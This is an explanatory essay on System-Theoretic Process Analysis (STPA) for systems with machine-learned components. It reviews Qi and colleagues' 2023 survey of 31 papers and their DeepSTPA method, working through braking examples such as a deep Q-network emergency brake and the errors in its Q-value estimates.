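# STPA for learning-enabled systems: the 2023 survey and the DeepSTPA method of Qi, Zhao and colleagues

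## What is STPA, and why is it hard to apply to machine learning?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out, before anything goes wrong, how a system could cause harm, so that its designers can prevent it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built it on a theory of accidents called the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Leveson reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use STPA widely.

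STPA was developed for systems whose behaviour people had specified, such as hydraulics, conventional software and crews with written procedures. Many such systems now contain parts that learn their behaviour from data. A system with at least one machine-learned component is called a learning-enabled system. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to these systems, then proposes an extension called DeepSTPA.

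*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* first appeared as a preprint on 21 February 2023, written by Yi Qi, Yi Dong, Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, all at the University of Liverpool. The version of 17 July added Siddartha Khastgir and Paul Jennings of the University of Warwick as authors and changed "A New Method" in the subtitle to "A New Practice". The eight-page paper went to the IEEE's conference on intelligent transportation systems that September.

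### Safety as a control problem

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly treat an accident as a chain of events, each directly causing the next. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their STPA handbook for practitioners, give the example of a tank that explodes. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure ruptures the tank, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers can break such a chain with a barrier, a backup or a thicker wall, and they can estimate the probability of the accident by multiplying the probabilities of the links. This reasoning holds as long as the parts behave independently and the accident starts with one of them failing.

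The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though every component did what its designers wanted, as Thomas recounts in *STPA Introduction* (2024). The spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, as planned. The movement shook the sensors in the footpads, within their design limits, and they sent a momentary signal to the onboard computer, as required. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines, as specified. The lander was still some 40 metres up, and it hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. An analyst who checked each component separately for failures would have found none.

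Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, concluded that safety is a control problem. In this view, a system stays safe while something enforces certain constraints on its behaviour, and accidents happen when that enforcement is inadequate. Enforcement can fail because a part breaks, a requirement is badly written, or managers ignore warnings. One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor in which cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters. To meet that constraint, the plant's software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it.

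### A braking loop

STAMP describes a system as a set of feedback loops. Leveson and Thomas's handbook uses the automatic wheel brakes of an airliner as its running example. The *controller* is the brake system control unit, a computer that decides when to brake. Its command to the brakes is a *control action*. The wheels and hydraulics that respond are the *controlled process*, and the signals they return (wheel speed, or the weight on the landing gear) are *feedback*. The computer uses this feedback to maintain a *process model*, its stored estimate of the situation, such as whether the aircraft has landed or is skidding. A control algorithm turns that estimate into commands.

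The crew and the computer form a second control loop above this one. Pilots arm the automatic brake, monitor it, and can switch it off and brake by hand, so the computer is both a controller of the wheels and a controlled process for the crew. The system's control structure is a diagram of all such loops, with commands running down and feedback running up. The arrows show only that a channel exists, so analysts still have to determine whether a command will arrive or have any effect.

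### The five steps

Qi and colleagues list five steps in STPA. Leveson and Thomas cover the same work in four because they derive the safety requirements along the way rather than in a separate step.

**Accidents and hazards.** The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as death or damage to the aircraft. They then agree on the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. "The aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is a hazard, and a more specific version is insufficient deceleration on landing. "Brake failure" is one possible cause rather than a hazard, and starting from it would narrow the search from the start.

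Analysts draw the system's control loops in a diagram called the control structure, roughly at first and in more detail as the design develops. The drawing alone can expose a flaw, such as a controller that has to make a decision without the feedback it needs.

**Unsafe control actions.** For every command in the diagram, analysts ask in which circumstances it would lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action (UCA) can take four forms, T1 to T4. The braking examples come from Leveson and Thomas.

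| Type | Braking example |
|---|---|
| T1: the controller does not give a command that safety requires | The automatic brake is armed but gives no brake command as the aircraft rolls out after landing |
| T2: the controller gives a command that creates a hazard | It brakes during a normal takeoff |
| T3: the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It brakes too long after touchdown |
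| T4: the command stops too soon or lasts too long | It releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Each entry has to name its context, such as "during a normal takeoff", because a brake command is not safe or unsafe in itself. T4 applies only to commands that have a duration, and T2 also covers commands of the wrong size or direction, such as braking too weakly or on one side only. T1 stays on the list even though the pilots may be able to brake by hand, because STPA assumes the worst case. Leveson and Thomas hold that the four types are provably complete, meaning that they cover every way a command can go wrong. Analysts can still miss a context, and the surprises a learned component causes tend to depend on context.

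The analysts next look for **causal scenarios**, which explain why a control action might be unsafe. Suppose the automatic brake stays off after landing. The anti-skid function, which pulses the brakes, may have briefly brought the measured wheel speed to zero, so that the computer's process model changed to "aircraft stopped". Or the computer may not have received a touchdown signal, because the wheels were hydroplaning on a wet runway or a filter delayed the reading. The analysts also look for cases in which a correct command isn't carried out, such as when a wiring error keeps the computer's braking order from reaching the actuator.

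Analysts turn each unsafe control action into a safety constraint, such as "the automatic brake must not brake during a normal takeoff." The scenarios give more specific requirements. For example, the anti-skid case might lead to a rule that a momentary wheel speed of zero never counts as a stop.

### What changes when a component is learned

In the anti-skid scenario, the cause is a line of code someone wrote that equates zero wheel speed with standing still. An engineer can find that line and change it. A neural network trained to brake a car has no such line. Its equivalents of the control algorithm and the process model are numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusted until the network scored well on its data. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) that the data "encode the requirements". A requirement can be missing from the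 data without any document showing the omission.

Suppose this car brakes late for a pedestrian at dusk. The log shows what the camera captured and when the command came, which is enough to record a T3 but not to tell why it happened. The training data may have held too few scenes at dusk, or the reward (the score that a system learning by trial and error is trained to maximise) may have penalised hard braking too heavily. Perhaps the developers chose a poor network architecture. Perhaps the test data had the same gap as the training data, so a model that should have failed the evaluation passed. The car could behave identically on the road in all these cases, but each needs a different repair. The central difficulty that *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* addresses is that failures in operation may not reveal their root causes, because those causes lie in development.

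"Root cause" is an awkward term here. Leveson argued in 2004 that a chain of causes has no natural beginning, and that the root an investigator names depends on where they chose to stop. By that argument, having too few dusk images is not a root cause either, since somebody set the budget for collecting them. Even so, an analysis has to look further back than the finished model if developers are to learn from it what to change.

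Other writers trace the difficulty to the assumptions of hazard analysis as a whole. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) says that traditional methods did well where behaviour was mostly deterministic and the system did not learn or acquire new capabilities, conditions that AI models can violate. It still prefers STPA to the older methods because a hierarchy of controllers can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), keeps the standard steps but says that analysts must reinterpret them for trained neural controllers.

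Some analysts have still used ordinary STPA for a learned controller. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an analysis carried out before the US Air Force let neural networks fly an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, in July 2023. The team had trained the networks by reinforcement learning in simulation. For the analysis, they treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around it would be enough.

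In the flight test, the command limiters clipped each command to a permitted range but did not check for dangerous combinations. They also kept no history, so oscillating commands could have grown unchecked. The remote pilot had no direct sign of what the network was doing, and the display could read "autonomy mode" when the network was not in control. Nobody had to look inside the network to find these faults, which is a real argument against adapting STPA at all. But the analysis was meant only to make a flight test safe, with the design already fixed. The team could use it to work out how to contain a bad command, but it was not meant to explain why the network might issue one or how to train a better network. That limit matters for a car that has to brake for pedestrians in ordinary traffic, because it cannot rely on a test pilot to switch it off.

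### The machine-learning lifecycle

If the causes lie in development, the analysis needs a description of the development process. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* uses the one from Ashmore and colleagues, who divide the life of a learned component into four stages, which Qi and colleagues call data preparation, model training, evaluation and deployment.

In data preparation, developers collect, label and clean examples, and add artificial ones where real ones are scarce or dangerous to collect. This produces separate training and test sets. In model training, they choose a type of model, a measure of error and the training settings, then run the training procedure to reduce the error. In evaluation, they check the trained model on the test set and sometimes also prove mathematically that it satisfies a stated property. In deployment, the model is put into the larger system, where its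 operators monitor and update it.

Developers often repeat these stages. If a model trains poorly, they go back for more data. If it fails evaluation, they return to the data or the training, depending on what the tests showed. They can also use examples gathered in use to train a new model. Ashmore and colleagues call the process iterative, and Qi and colleagues describe it as a spiral in which each round starts from the results of the last. This matters to a hazard analyst because a mistake made in one round can affect later ones. A mislabelled batch of images can survive several rounds of retraining, and a repair made after deployment can introduce a new fault into a model that had already passed its tests.

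STAMP allows an analysis to go that far. In 2004, Leveson already called for constraints on the development process as well as on operation, and the example control structure in her 2026 paper has one half for each. So the gap is in how people have applied STPA. As Qi and colleagues say in their abstract, people who apply it to learned components have not included the stages of machine learning in their control structures.

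Their paper pursues three questions. Does STPA need adapting for machine learning? How effective is it there? And can it be improved?

STPA's effectiveness is hard to establish even for conventional systems. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in all the comparisons made, STPA had found every scenario the traditional methods found, and many more. Leveson later wrote more cautiously that very few of the comparisons with HAZOP, a long-established method that looks for deviations from intended operation, were scientific, and that many pitted experienced HAZOP teams against STPA novices on simple systems. In the study Leveson rates highest, experts applied both methods at a fertilizer plant. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement on the cutoff of a gas supply valve, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The study covered only one plant, which had no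 learned components. For systems with learned components, Qi and colleagues examined the 31 papers.

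## What did the survey of 31 papers find?

Qi and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for papers that apply STPA to learning-enabled systems. They began with 144 papers and narrowed them to 59, then to the 31 they reviewed. They classified each paper from five perspectives.

| Perspective | Result among the 31 papers |
|---|---|
| Attributes of concern | All treat safety; 5 also treat security, 2 privacy and 1 reliability |
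| Objects under study | 11 concern road vehicles |
| Modifications | 17 modify STPA; 14 do not |
| Derivatives (what the analysis produces) | All derive requirements; 4 also derive test cases, and 4 new system architectures |
| Processes modelled | 29 model operation only; 2 also model development |

These counts are only limited evidence on whether STPA needs adapting for machine learning. Seventeen of the 31 papers changed the method, which shows that those researchers saw a reason to, but the other 14 completed an analysis without changing it. None of the survey's five perspectives measures whether the modified versions found hazards that the standard one missed, so the survey leaves open how effective STPA is for these systems. Every paper derived requirements, but this doesn't show effectiveness because any complete STPA ends in requirements.

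### Emergency braking without a driver

Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, studied autonomous emergency braking (AEB), which slows or stops a car when a collision is close. They assumed that the car drives itself and that nobody inside would touch the brakes. As the car approaches an object, it first receives a warning, and then its normal brakes slow it down. If the car comes nearer than the collision imminent braking distance, the emergency system takes over and brakes to keep it outside a fixed minimum safe distance. The other distance thresholds vary with the car's speed and the state of the road.

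The control structure is a single loop. A controller sends a braking force command to the brakes, the brakes slow the vehicle, and a state estimator combines readings from the vehicle's own sensors and from sensors that monitor its surroundings. The team wanted to prevent collisions with mobile objects, collisions with immobile objects, and passenger injuries from braking too hard. They had first sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and stationary things, but a dustbin didn't fit these categories because the wind can set it rolling. They therefore used "mobile" for anything that can move.

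One unsafe control action they identified is a missing brake command when the car is already inside the collision imminent braking distance. Another is a brake command too weak to slow the car at the required rate. To find the causes, they checked whether information could be missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed at the sensors, controller, actuator and controlled process. They then matched each problem to one of four reasons: spoofing, component failure, unmet electrical requirements or a communication failure. They included spoofing because they analysed safety and security together, and an attacker who fakes the speed reading can cause a crash just as a broken sensor can.

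None of the four reasons covers a neural network that runs exactly as built and still misjudges where a cyclist is going. The team did consider that a wrong prediction of an object's path could leave the controller sending no command when the car is too close, and they named a fault in image processing as a possible source of the error. But they assumed from the start that the braking system would have path predictions available. They therefore treated the part of the car most likely to contain a learned model as an input, and did not examine how it was built or trained.

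This limits what the resulting requirements can be used for. Sharma and colleagues require the system to command braking whenever the car is inside the threshold distance. This is sound for a braking controller, and they used their detailed requirements to look for gaps in an existing vehicle design. Someone training a path predictor would instead need to know, for example, which kinds of road user the data must include and how accurate the labels must be.

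Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the wider literature and concluded that little work had tried to derive requirements for learned components systematically and trace them back to the safety requirements of the whole system. A count of papers that "derive requirements" can therefore include many that set no requirements for the learned model itself.

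### A braking error traced to missing data

One of the two surveyed papers that cover development is a 2020 paper by Tomoko Kaneko and colleagues on a method named STAMP S&S. A companion paper on the same method, Kaneko and Yoshioka's *A five-layer model for analyses of complex socio-technical systems*, divides the control structure into five layers. The lowest is software, which includes data and AI. The next is the system layer, which holds the hardware, followed by the services that people provide, the businesses and other organisations with a stake in the system, and society, which includes laws, customs and the weather. Kaneko and Yoshioka chose this division because analysts had mostly applied STAMP to the three middle layers and had not examined software or society in detail.

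Kaneko and Yoshioka's driving example is a partly automated car in which both the driver and an AI module can command the brakes. In one unsafe control action, the AI module stops braking before the car has slowed enough. They list several possible causes. The driver might switch off the automation by accident, or the car might measure its speed as lower than it is. An attacker might tamper with the instruction that releases the automation, or overload the digital map the car relies on. The AI module's decision might also take precedence when the driver senses danger and brakes suddenly.

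Another cause arises during development, when the AI module's training data does not include a situation that the car later meets. This cause came from a standard STPA prompt to consider whether the controller's process model could be inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate. An analyst can therefore trace a braking error to the training data without inventing a new kind of cause.

However, their table of causes leaves out who chose the data, what feedback could have revealed the omission, and why the model passed its tests. To pursue those questions, an analyst would need a control structure that shows the people who collect the data and run the tests, and the information they receive.

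### Is the gap in STPA or in its use?

Qi and colleagues concluded that analysts who apply STPA to learning-enabled systems rarely model how the learned component is developed, and that none of the 31 studies examines the inside of the machine-learned model. They designed DeepSTPA to fill both gaps.

The studies leave out the development half of Leveson's general control structure. Both this half and the other, operation, run from legislatures and regulators down through company management. In development, managers hand down safety standards and receive hazard analyses and progress reports, while the people who implement the design receive safety constraints and report back through tests and reviews. The two halves also exchange information. A manufacturer has to tell its customers what it assumed about the conditions of use, and customers report back on how the product performs.

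Leveson applies the same reasoning to an accident that began with bad data. A computer on a Titan/Centaur rocket read its steering data from a load tape that contained a typing error. The error led to the loss of the rocket and the Milstar satellite it was carrying. Each developer thought somebody else was testing the software with the actual tape, but nobody was. In STAMP's terms, the developers had an incorrect process model of their own testing. The same explanation would apply almost unchanged to a badly labelled training set.

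*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems with machine-learned parts, also supports the view that this gap lies in how analysts use STPA rather than in STPA itself. It says STPA encourages analysts to consider a broad control structure, including human oversight and government regulation. Such a structure can also include the team that labels the images.

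Understandably, few analysts draw that team. Control structures can become very large, and Leveson allows analysts to focus on one part and treat the rest as its inputs or environment. But leaving out the development of a learned component excludes from the analysis the processes that gave the component its behaviour.

Labelling is one of those processes. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, 81% of their second labels agreed with their first. If pedestrian images were labelled with similar inconsistency, the car would be trained on those labels, and a diagram of the car in operation would have no controller responsible for preventing the problem.

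Leveson's general structure also gives analysts little specific help with machine learning. It has places for standards, test reports and hazard analyses, but analysts have to add the features of their own system and work out how the choice of a training set or a reward fits in. Qi and colleagues can offer guidance on this point for using STPA, rather than a correction to its underlying theory. Their revised subtitle, "A New Practice", suits that more modest claim.

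The case for looking inside the model is harder to judge from the survey. None of its five perspectives covers how deeply a study examined a network, so the finding depends on the authors' reading of the papers. Sharma and colleagues tried different levels of detail in their control loop. After several revisions, they decided that it should stay generic and that more detail would add nothing. But their braking system had no learned component in the loop, so their experience is a poor guide to whether more detail would help with a neural network.

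Better evidence comes from a thesis outside the 31 papers. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems*, Zimmermann (2022) applied STPA to Openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and found its neural network hard to capture in loss scenarios because it was a black box. Another analyst had therefore met the difficulty that Qi and colleagues describe in practice. Dividing the network into layers would not necessarily solve it, because knowing that an error arose in a particular layer helps only if an engineer can connect that layer to something they can change.

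### The search and the classification

The search would be hard for other researchers to repeat. The two preprint versions of the survey give different search terms but report the same totals of 144 and 59 papers, so a reader can't tell from the totals which terms produced the sample. The authors probably revised the description without running the search again, though two different searches could have produced the same totals at both stages.

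The search also missed a relevant master's thesis by Zimmermann. Zimmermann finished it in December 2022, less than three months before the first preprint, and its title uses "AI", which was not a search term. A review limited to published papers could reasonably leave out a thesis, but the missing term could have excluded papers too.

The survey also omits a 2022 proposal by Husen and colleagues, although its subject falls within the survey's scope. Husen and colleagues combine six modelling techniques, including STAMP/STPA, to connect the requirements of a machine-learning system with its design. They use a matrix to show which elements of the different models correspond. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, who discuss the proposal in their own survey, object that it does not explain why those elements are related.

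The survey's count of papers on road vehicles has a smaller discrepancy. The text lists 13 papers under that heading, but one is about a crane and another is about an underwater vehicle. Without those two, the total is 11, which matches the table.

A more serious problem is that some of the 31 papers may not be about learning-enabled systems in any useful sense. One is about ship-to-ship bunkering of liquefied natural gas, in which one vessel refuels another, and may involve no learned component. Sharma and colleagues studied a self-driving car, which could well contain learned parts, but they took the path predictions as given. Two others are a paper on using ChatGPT to carry out STPA and a braking study by Sun, Li and Zio.

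The doubtful entries limit what we can conclude from the counts. Analysts of a system with no learned component had no training process to model, so it would be unfair to count them among those who overlooked one. They also had no reason to adapt STPA to machine learning, so some of the 14 papers that leave STPA unmodified may be poor evidence that the standard method copes with learned components. The 17 modifications should also be interpreted with care, because an author may change STPA for reasons unrelated to learning. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, added security threats and a fixed scheme for listing causes.

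Most of these problems do not undermine the finding that analysts rarely model development. Only two of the 31 papers model it, and removing doubtful papers cannot raise that number. Even if the search missed 12 papers that all modelled development, 29 of the resulting 43 would still cover operation alone. But the survey cannot give a reliable rate for systems that actually contain learned components, because that rate depends on how many of the 29 belong in the sample.

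The claim that no study looks inside the model could be disproved more easily, by a single overlooked paper. Neither of the two omitted studies identified here disproves it. Zimmermann treated the network as a black box, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe Husen and colleagues' proposal as a way to link models of requirements and design, without mentioning a network's layers. Because the search terms are in doubt, it is safer to say only that Qi and colleagues found no such study among the 31 they read.

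## How does DeepSTPA extend the analysis?

DeepSTPA keeps the five steps into which Qi and colleagues divide STPA, starting with the losses analysts want to prevent and ending with requirements. The main change is in the second step, where analysts draw the control structure, which now extends along two axes. One axis follows the four stages of the machine-learning lifecycle, ending with the deployed system. Most analysts draw only that last stage. The other axis adds detail within a stage, down to single development activities and, inside the model, the layers of the neural network. A layer is a group of calculations that takes numbers from the previous layer and passes its results to the next.

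In the later steps, analysts then ask much the same questions about more items. For example, they can ask what happens if a reward function is missing, wrong or late, just as they would for a brake command. Qi and colleagues also divide T2, the type in which giving a command creates a hazard, into four subtypes: wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed.

### An earlier attempt with HAZOP

These four words come from HILLS, a 2022 method that shares three authors with DeepSTPA. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapted HAZOP to systems with learned components. A HAZOP team divides a system into parts and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each one. HILLS does this at three levels: the whole system, the machine-learning lifecycle and the inside of the model.

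Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object detector. At the system level, "no action" leads to an erratic trajectory, perhaps because the sensor sends no data. At the lifecycle level, a "wrong label" lowers the detector's accuracy. Qi, Conmy and colleagues call lifecycle-level problems like this latent hazards, because a bad label cannot damage anything until a machine acts on it.

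They found that the traditional guide words did not cover everything that goes wrong in machine learning, so they added five. Four of these reappear in DeepSTPA. The meanings below are from HILLS, and the braking examples are invented.

| Subtype of T2 | Meaning in HILLS | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A wrong setting or data value | A developer sets the learning rate far too high |
| Invalid | A data value or flow that is invalid, possibly because it conflicts with another component | A sensor reports speed in km/h to a network trained on metres per second |
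| Incomplete | Part of the data is missing | The simulator contains no children |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has altered the data | An attacker shifts the reported position of a pedestrian |

The fifth word, "incapable", describes data that people cannot label.

The subtypes do not conflict with the claim that STPA's four types are complete, since Leveson and Thomas also subdivide T2. Leveson and Thomas divide it by the size and direction of a command, which suits braking but is less useful for a training set. "Perturbed" fits less well than the other three words because it describes a cause. In ordinary STPA, analysts consider attackers in the next step, when they ask why a command might be unsafe.

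Moving from HAZOP to STPA also helps analysts connect findings at different levels, a problem that HILLS left open. Qi, Conmy and colleagues suggested matching guide words, so that "no localisation" at one level might explain "no action" at another, but conceded that this works only if experts choose the same words. They also sketched a network linking causes to effects, with illustrative probabilities. In a control structure, an analyst can instead follow the arrows from the people who label images to the training process, the model and finally the vehicle.

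### Emergency braking with a deep Q-network

The case study in the published DeepSTPA paper is an emergency brake controlled by a deep Q-network (DQN). For each action available to the car, this neural network estimates a Q-value, the total reward the car can expect from now on if it takes that action. The car then takes the action with the highest Q-value.

A DQN learns by acting and observing rewards, usually in a simulator, so developers do not collect a fixed set of labelled examples in advance. Qi and colleagues therefore replace the data preparation stage with environment preparation. They name three mishaps to prevent (M1 to M3) and identify five unsafe control actions.

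| Label | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The reward function is incomplete |
| UCA-2 | The hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training) are wrong |
| UCA-3 | The system gives no correct braking signal |
| UCA-4 | The kernel or stride of a convolutional layer is too large |
| UCA-5 | The estimated Q-value differs from the true one |

An ordinary STPA of the car would find UCA-3. The other four concern how people built the network or what happens inside it.

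These entries are easier to judge against a published braking system. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) trained a DQN to brake for a pedestrian who may or may not cross the road. Every tenth of a second, the network chooses between no braking and weak, medium or strong braking (deceleration of 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s²).

**The environment.** In the simulator, the car starts at 10 to 60 km/h and the pedestrian crosses in half of the episodes, at 2 to 4 metres per second. The slowest pedestrian in training moves at 7.2 km/h, faster than most people walk. An analyst who included environment preparation in the control structure would have good reason to question that range of pedestrian speeds. The network later passed a standard European test with a pedestrian at 5 km/h without a collision, but that test gave the car four seconds before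 it would reach the pedestrian, the longest time used in training.

Chae and colleagues' reward function penalises collisions and braking, especially braking when the pedestrian is far away. The collision penalty is 100 plus 0.01 times the square of the car's speed in metres per second. They included speed so that the reward would favour slowing down before an unavoidable crash. A reward without the speed term would be a clear case of UCA-1.

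Even with the term, the penalty is about 102.8 for a crash at 60 km/h and about 100.3 for one at 20 km/h. That difference looks small, given how much worse a pedestrian's injuries would be at the higher speed. But Chae and colleagues report that the trained network braked fully in the crashes that occurred, so we can't conclude from the formula alone that the reward was faulty. The reward also has no term for a collision with a car following behind, which could happen when the vehicle brakes hard. A designer who had listed that collision as a loss would have noticed the omission.

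Collisions are rare in training, so the network had few chances to learn from them. Chae and colleagues stored collision records separately in what they call a trauma memory and added 10 of them to every batch of 32 ordinary records. Training settled after about 2,000 episodes with this memory, but the results kept fluctuating without it. The number of collision records per batch is a hyperparameter, and setting it to zero would therefore be a plausible example of UCA-2.

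UCA-4 cannot occur in the network built by Chae and colleagues, because none of its layers has a kernel or a stride. A kernel is the small window that a convolutional layer slides across an image or similar grid, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. If the stride is wider than the kernel, the layer skips some pixels, and a distant pedestrian may cover only a few. Instead of an image, this network receives 15 numbers: the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position in two directions, at each of the last five time steps. These pass through five hidden layers of 100, 70, 50, 70 and 100 units to four outputs, one for each braking action. Every layer is fully connected, meaning that each unit receives all the outputs of the layer before.

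UCA-4 makes sense for a brake that works directly from camera images, or for a separate network that detects the pedestrian. In the second case, the fault is in the detection network rather than the DQN, and the control structure should show both components.

### How a wrong estimate stops the car from braking

UCA-5 depends on how a DQN chooses an action. It picks the option with the largest Q-value, a rule called argmax. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a pedestrian has just stepped into the road. The true Q-values are all negative because every option carries some penalty.

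| Action | True Q-value | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not brake | −60 | **−5** | −50 |
| Brake weakly | −35 | −34 | −25 |
| Brake moderately | −15 | −16 | −5 |
| Brake strongly | **−8** | −9 | **+2** |

The best action is to brake strongly. In estimate A, three of the values are nearly right, but the network's value for not braking is much too high. At −5, it is the largest of the four, so argmax selects "do not brake". In estimate B, all four values are wrong by 10, but the car still brakes strongly because their order has not changed.

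A single bad choice lasts a tenth of a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 1.7 metres. The network then chooses again, but its inputs will have changed very little, so it may well make the same mistake several times in a row.

Qi and colleagues trace UCA-5 to four causes, C1 to C4, and derive four requirements, R1 to R4. Chae and colleagues' training procedure independently shows how such errors can arise and what developers could require in response.

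The network learns by moving each estimate towards a target:

target = reward received + γ × highest estimated Q-value in the next state

Here γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The network learns partly from its own estimates, because the target includes one. Taking the highest of several uncertain estimates favours any that happen to be too high, and training can pass this overestimation back to earlier states. Chae and colleagues calculate the targets with a separate copy of the network that they update only periodically. This makes training steadier, but the targets are still estimates.

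Missing experience can also cause errors. If the simulator rarely produces a certain situation, the network gets little evidence about what each action would lead to there. Developers could set a requirement on the environment, such as a minimum number of episodes for every combination of car speed, pedestrian speed and distance.

They could also require a direct check during evaluation. A simulator can return to the same moment repeatedly, so developers can force each of the four actions, let the network drive from there, and compare the resulting rewards with the network's estimates. The published collision rates show why this would be useful. In 10,000 trials at each setting, Chae and colleagues recorded no collisions when the car was at least 1.5 seconds from the pedestrian's path as the pedestrian began to cross. At 1.3 seconds, 0.74% of trials ended in a collision, and at 0.9 seconds,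 61% did. They concluded that the car had been going too fast for even full braking to prevent these collisions.

The cause of the collisions in the 1.3-second trials is uncertain. At 60 km/h, the car would be 21.7 metres away and had to stop 3 metres short. Full braking takes about 14.2 metres, which leaves roughly a quarter of a second to react. A delay in the simulated brakes could have used up that time. The network could also have taken too long to recognise that the pedestrian was crossing, or have undervalued braking early. The collision rate does not distinguish between these explanations, but comparing estimated and actual rewards could.

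A learner also has to explore during training by trying actions that currently look inferior, or it may never discover that one of them is better. A common method is to choose actions at random a small fraction of the time. If exploration is poor, some Q-values will be based on very little experience, so it is reasonable to require a better exploration policy.

A deployed brake should not explore. If it chose at random in 5% of its decisions, with all four actions equally likely, it would have about a 53% chance of departing from its preferred action at least once during two seconds of emergency braking, or 20 decisions. The requirement must therefore specify the stage it applies to. The training process must explore enough, and the deployed controller must always take the action with the highest estimate, subject to whatever safeguards surround it. Showing the lifecycle in the control structure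 helps analysts see when a rule that is necessary in one stage would be dangerous in another.

### An underwater vehicle that sees double

In the first preprint, Qi and colleagues used an underwater vehicle as a case study. The vehicle detects objects with YOLOv3, a neural network that draws boxes around the things it recognises in an image. Such a detector often draws several boxes around one object, so a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest confidence score and deletes any other box for the same kind of object that overlaps it by more than a set threshold. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

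Suppose the detector draws two boxes around one dock, with an overlap of 0.6. The clean-up step deletes the weaker box if the threshold is 0.5, because the overlap exceeds the threshold, but keeps both boxes if the threshold is 0.7. In the HILLS example, the vehicle plans its path from the detector's output, so a duplicate box could give it a second, slightly different position to steer towards.

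Lowering the threshold is not always safer. If two real objects stand close together and their boxes overlap by 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 deletes one of the boxes. A requirement therefore has to specify which objects the vehicle will meet and how close together they may be.

This example is a better reason to look inside the model than the kernel is. The threshold is a single number that a developer chose, and changing it predictably affects which boxes are kept. But it belongs to a fixed rule that runs after the network's layers. An analyst could find it by listing the settings that developers choose, as in the lifecycle level of HILLS, without examining the layers one by one.

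### Is a layer a controller?

DeepSTPA departs furthest from ordinary STPA in its layer-wise step. For Leveson and Thomas, control means making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, and it usually includes supervising whatever is being controlled. A layer in a trained network does neither, since it multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, passes on the results, and gets no feedback on what the next layer does with them. During training, information about errors does travel backwards through the layers, but the training algorithm uses it to adjust the weights. If anything here is a controller, it is the training algorithm or the developer who set it up.

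Leveson and Thomas allow a control structure to show information that is neither a command nor feedback, and the numbers passing between layers fit that description. Analysts skip such information when they look for unsafe control actions and consider it later, when they look for causes.

UCA-4 and UCA-5 may not qualify as unsafe control actions under the same definitions. A description of an unsafe control action has to specify the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. "The kernel is too large" includes neither a controller nor a context. HILLS had listed an unsuitable kernel size as a cause, with wrong outputs as its effect.

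UCA-4 is easy to fix because somebody chose the kernel. It could read: "The developer sets a stride of 16 pixels when the car must detect pedestrians 10 pixels wide." The developer is now the controller, and the choice of stride is the control action. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* takes this approach with an app that recommends hiking trails. It treats the language model as an unreliable component, and the data scientists who change the model or its instructions as controllers. One unsafe control action is upgrading the model without thorough analysis, possibly because the data scientists trust the new version too much. UCA-1 and UCA-2 can be rewritten the same way, with the people who choose the reward and the settings as controllers.

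UCA-5 cannot. A Q-value is the network's prediction of what will follow from an action, and Leveson and Thomas count predictions as part of a controller's process model. They warn against including a mistaken belief in the description of an unsafe control action. Here, the unsafe action is that the network does not command braking when a pedestrian is crossing within the car's path, and the wrong Q-value is one possible reason.

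UCA-5 is also too broad. Estimated and true Q-values will almost always differ a little, and even a large difference can be harmless, as in estimate B. The trauma memory may create such differences to improve safety. By showing the network collisions more often than they occur, it can make risky actions look worse than they are. A requirement that estimates match true values everywhere would treat this as a flaw. A more useful requirement would be that, in a specified set of emergencies, errors never make a less safe action score highest.

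The best defence of Qi and colleagues is that STPA encourages analysts to add detail in this way. Leveson and Thomas call it "zooming in", and their aircraft example shows two controllers inside the brake computer, one for automatic braking and one for the hydraulics. Hobbs et al. (2022) likewise applied STPA to the internal elements of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. Leveson and Thomas add that mistakes about who controls whom seldom change the results much, because a problem missed in one step usually turns up in the next. By that reasoning, it matters little whether analysts list an oversized kernel as an unsafe control action or as a cause, as long as somebody notices and changes it. Drawing the layers prompts analysts to ask about the kernel, which they might never do if the diagram showed the network as a single box.

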